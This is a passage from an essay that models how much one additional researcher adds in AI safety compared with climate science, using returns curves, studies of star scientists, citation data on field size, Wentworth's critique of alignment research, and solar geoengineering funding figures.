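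The natural experiments show that leaders are hard to replace, because coauthors and German departments suffered lasting losses once leaders were gone. But outsiders soon produced highly cited work on topics that leaders had worked on before they died, which suggests that someone else would have made some of the leaders' discoveries. A leader's citations therefore probably overstate how much a field would lose without that leader.

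The Coles' suggestion about reducing the number of scientists also requires knowing in advance whom to keep. In the earlier example where σ is 1.3 and half the variance in output is foreseeable, the most promising 10% of researchers produce 36% of the output. A field that kept only those people would lose the other 64%, and more if their own output depended on help from everyone else.

### What might apply to a field of several hundred people

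All of these studies concern established sciences, so applying them to AI safety requires inference. AI safety's small size may be less of an obstacle than it seems, because the subfields in the star-death research are very narrow. The example Azoulay and colleagues give, built around a paper on yeast, contains only 72 related articles. The more important difference is that life scientists had agreed methods, stable funding and a long record of results, all of which are less developed in AI safety.

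Like inequality in output, leaders' effects on other researchers don't change the comparison between AI safety and climate science if leaders are equally common and equally helpful in both fields. However, a leader who improves the work of 47 others affects about 8% of a field of 600 and less than 0.1% of a field of 60,000. One leader's good or bad ideas can therefore affect a much larger share of AI safety than of climate science.

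Training is probably the most transferable benefit. In Borjas and Doran's data, students of Soviet émigrés went on to publish 0.2–0.3 more papers a year than other students, even compared with students at the same institution. Better students choosing better supervisors may explain some of this difference, and one leader can supervise only so many people. Still, a young field has a high proportion of beginners, and in Germany, beginners benefited most from strong local colleagues.

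Leaders also influence what other people work on. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that some control over entry could help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's results. But a small field may settle on too few approaches.

Suppose that AI safety has ten independent approaches to a problem, each with a 10% chance of working, and that 60 people are enough to test each one. If the 600 researchers divide evenly among all ten, the chance that at least one works is

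1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%

If a respected leader persuades everyone to concentrate on three approaches with the same 10% chance, the chance that at least one works falls to 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. To make up for the lost variety, each of the three would need a 30% chance of working, either because the leader chose well or because 200 people are more likely to make an approach succeed. Tripling the chance through judgement alone would be difficult, given how little the experienced safety researchers in *TASTE* agreed about ordinary proposals. Concentrating would compare better if many of the ten approaches were clearly hopeless, or if 60 people were too few to test one properly.

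Azoulay and colleagues expect insiders to take over more often after a leader departs in fields that depend on expensive, specialised equipment. Parts of climate science depend on supercomputers and large shared models, and some AI safety research requires access to unreleased models inside a few companies. In these areas, a leader's departure would probably bring in fewer outsiders than it did in the life sciences. Much other AI safety work needs only a publicly available model and modest computing power, so newcomers with different ideas can enter more easily.

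## What one more researcher adds in a young field and in a mature one

The formula k/N gives the value of one more researcher who is as productive as the field's average member. Real newcomers may be more or less productive. Because returns diminish, even an equally able newcomer adds less than existing members did.

With logarithmic returns, the average value per existing member is k · ln(N)/N, which is ln(N) times what the next person adds. The average is therefore 6.4 times the next person's contribution in a field of 600 and 11 times in a field of 60,000. Dividing each field's total achievement by its headcount would put AI safety ahead by a factor of 58, although the next person to join adds 100 times as much to AI safety as to climate science.

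### Who the newcomer is

Suppose first that newcomers are random draws from the same output distribution as existing members, with σ = 1.3. The median newcomer produces only about 43% of the average, but the expected addition equals the average because a few newcomers produce several times the average. A funder paying for 100 new positions should therefore use the average, and so should someone who knows nothing about their own prospects.

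Now suppose that people join in order of ability and the field has taken the top 10% of its pool. The last person in is at the 90th percentile and produces about 5.3 times as much as the pool's median. The field's average member produces 11.8 times as much as the median, so the last entrant adds about 45% of the average. In general, if a field has taken the top fraction p of its pool and z is the cutoff on a standard bell curve,

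last entrant ÷ average member = p · exp(σz − σ²/2) / Φ(σ − z)

| Share of the pool already in the field | All output foreseeable | Half of the variance foreseeable |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 58% | 70% |
| 10% | 45% | 59% |
| 50% | 24% | 40% |

A factor of 43% or 45% is small compared with a hundredfold difference in the number of researchers, and it cancels if it applies to both fields, unless one field has recruited a larger share of its potential researchers. If AI safety has recruited the top 1% of its potential researchers and climate science the top half, the advantage of joining AI safety rises from a factor of 100 to 244, or to about 175 if only half of the variance in output is foreseeable.

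### How quickly returns fall

The factor of 100 comes from assuming logarithmic returns. In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt gives a reason to expect them in research. Suppose a field contains many separate problems, their difficulty ranges fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and harder problems are no more valuable than easy ones on average. Then about as many problems take 10 to 100 days as take 100 to 1,000 days. Solving the second group takes ten times as much work and does the same amount of good. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore brings the same gain as the one before, and the same is true of each doubling.

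The argument doesn't require researchers to choose problems well. Returns are roughly logarithmic whether they start with the problems that offer the most benefit for the effort or with the easiest ones. If they know nothing about the problems and work on all of them in parallel, returns fall a little more slowly. In one of Cotton-Barratt's examples, with 100 problems that are each 5% harder than the one before, doubling the effort from 1,000 to 2,000 units divided the value of a further unit by 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would divide it by 2. With 200 problems, the value was divided by 1.9.

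Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *The law of logarithmic returns*, finds some support for logarithmic returns in data on drug approvals and the history of research. Computer chips also fit the pattern. Bloom and colleagues, in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that doubling the density of chips every two years takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Each researcher therefore adds less than an eighteenth as many doublings as before, which is what k/N predicts. But the shape of the curve depends on what we count as value. The returns look far better if we count transistors, because each doubling adds as many as all the earlier ones together.

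Cotton-Barratt measures effort as all the work done in a field so far, rather than this year's headcount. If a field with N researchers has always grown at a steady annual rate g, its past work comes to N / ln(1 + g) researcher-years. At 21% growth, the 600 AI safety researchers have about 3,150 researcher-years behind them. At 10% growth, the 60,000 climate researchers have about 630,000. Climate science therefore has 100 times as many researchers but about 200 times as much past work, so headcounts understate the younger field's advantage by half. Both growth rates are rough, and neither field has grown steadily.

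The logarithmic approximation can fail near the beginning or end of a field, and where one discovery is worth far more than the next. AI safety is near its beginning, and it might turn on one decisive discovery, so we should try other curves. If value grows with the square root of headcount, V = c · √N, one more researcher adds c / (2√N). This is c/49 in AI safety and c/490 in climate science, a ratio of only 10. More generally, if V = c · N^a, the ratio is 100^(1 − a):

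| Returns | Advantage of the field with a hundredth of the people |
|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 100 |
| Square root (a = 0.5) | 10 |
| a = 0.75 | 3.2 |
| Proportional to headcount (a = 1) | 1 |

These ratios assume the same constant, c, in both fields, and that assumption means something different for each curve. The value of one more researcher is roughly the gain from enlarging the field by 1%, divided by the number of people in that 1%. That number is 6 in AI safety and 600 in climate science, so if a 1% enlargement does equal good in both fields, the ratio is 100 whatever the curve. The square-root curve gives 10 because, with the same c, a 1% enlargement does ten times as much good in climate science as in AI safety. That may be right, since a larger field may have more worthwhile problems open at once, but someone who argues for square-root returns also rejects the premise that equal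 proportional growth does equal good.

### When a field is too small

All these curves assume that an extra person never adds more than the previous one. Feng argues that this tends to hold where benefits are independent and add up, as with malaria bed nets, but can fail where one person's work makes another's more useful.

*A cause can be too neglected* describes how returns can increase at first. Its author, who initially saw neglect as an advantage, had looked into very obscure problems, such as the welfare of fish used as bait. The first people to take up such a problem have to build up the knowledge from nothing, found organisations where everyone is a beginner, and persuade funders who have never heard of the problem to care about it. The first person may achieve almost nothing directly, but the tenth benefits from this early work.

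A simple curve with this property is

V(N) = (k/2) · ln(1 + N²/M²)

value of one more researcher ≈ k · N / (N² + M²)

where M is the size at which a newcomer adds the most. Far above M, the value is close to k/N again. Far below it, each newcomer adds more than the last. If M is the same in both fields, the advantage of joining AI safety depends on M as follows:

| Size at which a newcomer adds the most (M) | Advantage of AI safety |
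|---|---|
| 100 | 97 |
| 600 | 50 |
| 6,000 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 0.1 |

The order reverses once M exceeds 6,000, which is ten times the assumed size of AI safety. An M that large seems unlikely, because the field has dozens of organisations, training programmes and regular funders, and so has already done much of the usual set-up work.

Set-up costs matter more for a new speciality within either field. If M is 100, one newcomer to a group of ten adds about k/1,010, less than the k/617 the same person would add to a field of 600. If 90 people joined the group of ten together, each would add k/263 on average. A reader of *A cause can be too neglected* similarly argued that we should judge neglectedness by the size of the investment we are prepared to make.

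### New ideas in large fields

AI safety probably has easier problems left than climate science does. In Cotton-Barratt's model, if researchers solve the easiest problems first, the difficulty of the next problem is proportional to the work already done. Climate science has had 200 times as much work done, so if both fields started with a similar mix of problems, its next problems would be about 200 times as hard.

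A newcomer to a young field may also find it easier to change what other people work on. The best evidence comes from *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (Chu and Evans, 2021), which used 90 million papers and 1.8 billion citations in 241 subjects to study what happens to new ideas when a field publishes more papers each year.

Chu and Evans expected large fields to progress more slowly for two reasons. Overloaded readers and reviewers make sense of new papers by relating them to famous ones, which encourages authors to stay close to established work. When many new ideas appear at once, they also compete for attention, and none has time to spread through the field.

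The citation data fit these expectations. In a subject with 1,000 papers a year, the ranking of the 50 most-cited papers changes a lot from one year to the next (the correlation is 0.25), while in a subject with 100,000 papers a year it is more stable (0.74). The less-cited half of electrical engineering papers received 43.7% of the field's citations when it published about 10,000 papers a year, and slightly more than 20% when it published 100,000.

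Chu and Evans also measured disruption. A paper counts as disruptive if later papers that cite it tend not to cite the older work it built on, which suggests that it has replaced that work.

| Papers a year in the field | Disruptive papers | Papers among the most disruptive 5% | Number of the latter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 49% | 8.8% | 88 |
| 10,000 | 27% | 3.6% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 13% | 0.6% | 600 |

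The last column, the first multiplied by the third, lets us compare the marginal paper with the average one. When a field grows from 10,000 papers to 100,000, it gains 240 highly disruptive papers, or one for every 375 added. In a field of 1,000 papers, one in 11 is highly disruptive. Across the whole table, a hundredfold increase in papers brings about seven times as many highly disruptive ones, which is slightly worse than square-root returns.

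AI safety and climate science differ in size by less than that. AI safety has roughly 1,300 conference papers a year by Silva's count, and climate science has between 14,000 and 41,000 papers. If we interpolate between Chu and Evans's figures, somewhat under half of papers would be disruptive in a field the size of AI safety, and between 17% and 25% in one the size of climate science. A newcomer's paper would be two or three times as likely to disrupt earlier work in AI safety as in climate science.

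Even this difference may be due more to a field's age than to its size. Young fields are usually small, and may change quickly because nobody has yet found a good approach. Chu and Evans's supplementary analysis compared each subject with itself over time and controlled for the calendar year. In that analysis, a tenfold increase in papers raised the correlation between yearly rankings by 0.09, about as much as 15 years of ageing. A hundredfold increase would raise it by 0.18, little more than a third of the gap between 0.25 and 0.74. Chu and Evans say they can't rule out other causes.

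AI safety may not count as a small field for this purpose either. Artificial intelligence is one of the ten largest subjects in Chu and Evans's data, and safety researchers who publish at machine-learning conferences share reviewers and readers with other AI researchers. Climate science is made up of many specialities, and Chu and Evans accept that progress may now happen in areas narrower than the subjects they measured.

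### Few mentors and unclear problems

A young field also wastes more of its newcomers' effort. If it lacks supervisors, an extra junior may add only a fifth of what they could with guidance, as in the model of seniors and juniors above. Newcomers with original ideas may not speed up the field much either. Suppose each of them needs about 20 years to complete their approach, with a standard deviation of 5 years, and any approach would solve the problem. With ten of them, the first would finish after about 12 years on average, and an eleventh would bring that date forward by less than three months.

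In *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth (2024) makes the harsher argument that most newcomers to AI safety drift to tractable but unimportant problems. Wentworth, an alignment researcher who favours theoretical work, compares them to a drunk man who loses his keys in a park and looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there.

The main cause in this account is selection. One newcomer looks for a way to get an AI system to reveal what it knows even when something has tampered with the sensors people rely on. After a few months, this person correctly concludes that they are getting nowhere and moves to policy work. Another newcomer studies debate, in which AI systems argue with each other before a human judge. This person soon gets small but tangible results, so they stay and funders keep paying them.

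If people leave hard problems at a higher rate than easy ones year after year, a field can shift toward easy problems even if nobody's judgement is poor. Suppose 100 newcomers divide equally between hard and easy problems, and each year 30% of those working on hard problems and 10% of those working on easy ones leave. After five years, about 8 people remain on the hard problems and 30 on the easy ones.

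Wentworth adds that people flinch from a hard problem when they see no way to begin, then find reasons to work on something easier. AI companies also prefer theories of safety that let them keep racing. Wentworth blames recruitment through university clubs for bringing in ordinary science students. Wentworth would rather recruit people with about the technical knowledge of a postdoctoral physicist, who can borrow tools from other subjects, and have them form a community mostly separate from the existing field.

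Wentworth takes it as given that most current work is unimportant and refers readers elsewhere for the case. Many of the replies to *The Field of AI Alignment* dispute exactly that:

- Theorists disagree about which problems are the hard ones. One reader thought that persisting with a doomed or irrelevant approach had probably been as common a mistake as choosing easy problems.
- Another thought the field made its worst mistake by waiting too long to experiment on real AI systems. Without such experiments, theorists get little feedback on whether their work will ever be useful.
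- A third pointed out that many academics dismissed GPT-2, an early language model, although it turned out to be a step towards much more capable systems. Work that looks shallow can lead somewhere.

Readers also disputed the claim about recruitment. One who was familiar with the MATS fellowship replied that only about 20% of its recent participants were undergraduates and that about half of those accepted were working professionals. Another asked whether anyone had checked that physicists make progress on the core problems, a claim Wentworth supports mainly with personal experience. Others supported the account of incentives. One had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety over two years and thought the vast majority did comfortable, tractable work.

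A later reviewer of the essay objected that choosing tractable problems is often sensible. If a hard problem is worth 100 times as much as an easy one but a newcomer is 1,000 times less likely to solve it, the easy one is the better choice. The selection process is still worrying, because it would push people towards easy problems even when they should choose hard ones. Newcomers who drift towards faults that standard tests can measure may now add little, because Chen and colleagues' agents already beat experienced researchers' ideas on those faults at low cost.

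If Wentworth is right, it may seem that joining AI safety is worth much less than its small headcount suggests. But the argument applies to existing researchers too. Let f be the fraction of people who work on problems that matter. Only f · N people are then doing useful work, and a newcomer has a chance f of joining them. With logarithmic returns, the expected value of a newcomer is

f · k / (f · N) = k/N

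which is the same as before. With f = 10%, a newcomer who does stay on the important problems is one of about 60 people and adds k/60, ten times the usual amount, while the other nine in ten add nothing. The average falls only if newcomers drift more than the people already there. If 5% of newcomers end up on important problems, compared with 10% of existing researchers, a newcomer's expected value halves. With square-root returns the two effects don't cancel fully, and an f of 10% reduces the average newcomer's value by about two-thirds.

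### Shared tools and young specialities in climate science

Climate science offers newcomers resources that a young field has yet to build. A doctoral student can start with decades of weather data and tested models, and may be able to produce a useful regional study within a year or two. The easiest problems may be gone, but better tools make the remaining ones easier than they would have been for the field's founders.

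The field also contains small, young specialities, such as solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight back into space. SRM360's *Who Funds Work on Solar Geoengineering?* (2026) reports $267 million in known funding for all work on the subject through 2025. Of this, $214 million arrived in 2021–2025, 11 times as much as in 2011–2015. After adjustment for inflation, recent funding averaged about $44 million a year. By comparison, philanthropists alone spent around $15 billion on limiting climate change in 2024.

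About half of the total went to research, mostly at universities, and 28% went to a single company, Stardust Solutions. If half of the recent $44 million a year pays for research, and a full-time researcher costs $150,000 a year including equipment and overheads, the money supports about 150 FTEs, which would make the speciality a quarter of the assumed size of AI safety. The cost per person is a guess, and many researchers cost far less. For example, the Degrees Initiative, a nonprofit that funds solar geoengineering research in developing countries, has supported more than 259 researchers in 27 countries with just over $5 million in grants.

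These researchers can use tools that climate science already had. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Solar Radiation Modification (SRM) Primer* describes a joint project in which several modelling groups have run the same simulations of solar geoengineering since 2011. A newcomer can compare a new result with theirs without building a climate model. The Degrees Initiative is also supporting an open database of detailed local climate data, because producing such data takes each team a lot of work.

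Shared tools have not removed every obstacle. Teams funded by the Degrees Initiative since 2018 had published 50 papers by October 2025, about one for every five people supported, although some of those people may have joined recently. Mentors are scarce here as well. The initiative's *Expansion Grants* will go to four established teams, partly to give their leaders the resources to train younger modellers. CMIP (2026), the project through which the world's climate-modelling groups compare their results, reported after a March 2026 workshop in Kyoto that scientists from poorer countries remain underrepresented in developing and analysing the models.

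A small speciality is a better choice than the rest of its field only if it is small relative to its importance. If speciality i has constant kᵢ and headcount Nᵢ, one more person adds kᵢ/Nᵢ. When people are divided among specialities in proportion to importance, one more person adds k/N in every speciality, and choosing a smaller one gains nothing. Solar geoengineering has 150 of the field's 60,000 people, or 0.25%. If it also had 0.25% of the importance, a newcomer would add k/60,000, the same as in any other speciality.

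If solar geoengineering had 5% of the importance of all climate research, a newcomer would add 0.05k/150, or k/3,000. That is 20 times as much as in climate science generally and a fifth as much as in AI safety. To match AI safety, solar geoengineering would need to account for a quarter of the value of all climate research. Few people would value it that highly, and some worry that companies or governments could use the technology as an excuse to keep burning fossil fuels. Still, climate researchers who choose their speciality carefully can make up much of the advantage that AI safety has when whole fields are compared. The choice of topic also matters within AI safety, where some topics are more crowded than others.

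### From a raw count to the value of one person

The full comparison starts with the assumed headcounts and adds one step at a time. It assumes that output is equally unequal in both fields (σ = 1.3), that returns are logarithmic, and that k is the same in both. The exceptional entrant is someone a good selection process would place in the top 1% when half the variance is foreseeable. Such a person produces, on average, 8 times as much as the average researcher.

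| Step | AI safety | Climate science | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw headcount | 600 | 60,000 | 100 |
| Quality-adjusted headcount | 1,400 | 139,700 | 100 |
| Value of an average entrant | k/600 | k/60,000 | 100 |
| Value of an exceptional entrant | k/75 | k/7,500 | 100 |

Adjusting for quality doesn't change the result for an average entrant, even if one field has better people. A higher average weight raises the newcomer's output and the work already under way by the same factor, so the value stays at k/N.

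An exceptional entrant adds 8 times as much as an average one in either field, so choosing the wrong field also loses 8 times as much. But few people would be exceptional in both. Someone who would be exceptional in climate science and average in AI safety would add k/7,500 in climate science and k/600 in AI safety, which is 12.5 times as much. Someone with the opposite talents would add 800 times as much in AI safety as in climate science.

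Changing one assumption at a time shows how much each matters for the average entrant:

| Changed assumption | Advantage of AI safety |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| AI safety has taken the top 1% of its pool and climate science the top half | 244 (for the last entrant) |
| All past work counts, instead of this year's headcount | 200 |
| AI safety has 3,000 researchers and climate science 35,000 | 12 |
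| Value grows with the square root of headcount, with the same constant | 10 |
| A newcomer adds the most in a field of 6,000 | 1 |
| k is 100 times as large for climate science | 1 |
| k is 100 times as large for AI safety | 10,000 |

The relative size of k affects the answer most, since informed people could disagree about it by more than a factor of 100. The shape of the returns matters second most, though it would remove the advantage by itself only if the minimum useful size were very large. Differences in who joins change the result by a factor of two or three.

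Several moderate changes can together reverse the advantage of AI safety, even if none of them does so alone. With 3,000 researchers in AI safety, 35,000 in climate science and square-root returns, one more researcher does 3.4 times as much good in AI safety as in climate science. For a person who would be exceptional in climate science and average in AI safety, this ratio is 0.4, so they would do more than twice as much good in climate science, even with the same constant for both fields.

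The choice is also more sensitive to k for someone with exceptional talent for climate science alone than for the average entrant. Suppose that k for AI safety is proportional to the risk of extinction from AI, and that the two fields have equal k if the AI specialists' 3% estimate of that risk is right. If the experienced forecasters' 0.38% is right instead, the average entrant's advantage in AI safety falls from 100 to about 13, so AI safety is still clearly the better choice. For the person with exceptional talent, the advantage falls from 12.5 to 1.6, and a modest error in either headcount could reverse it.
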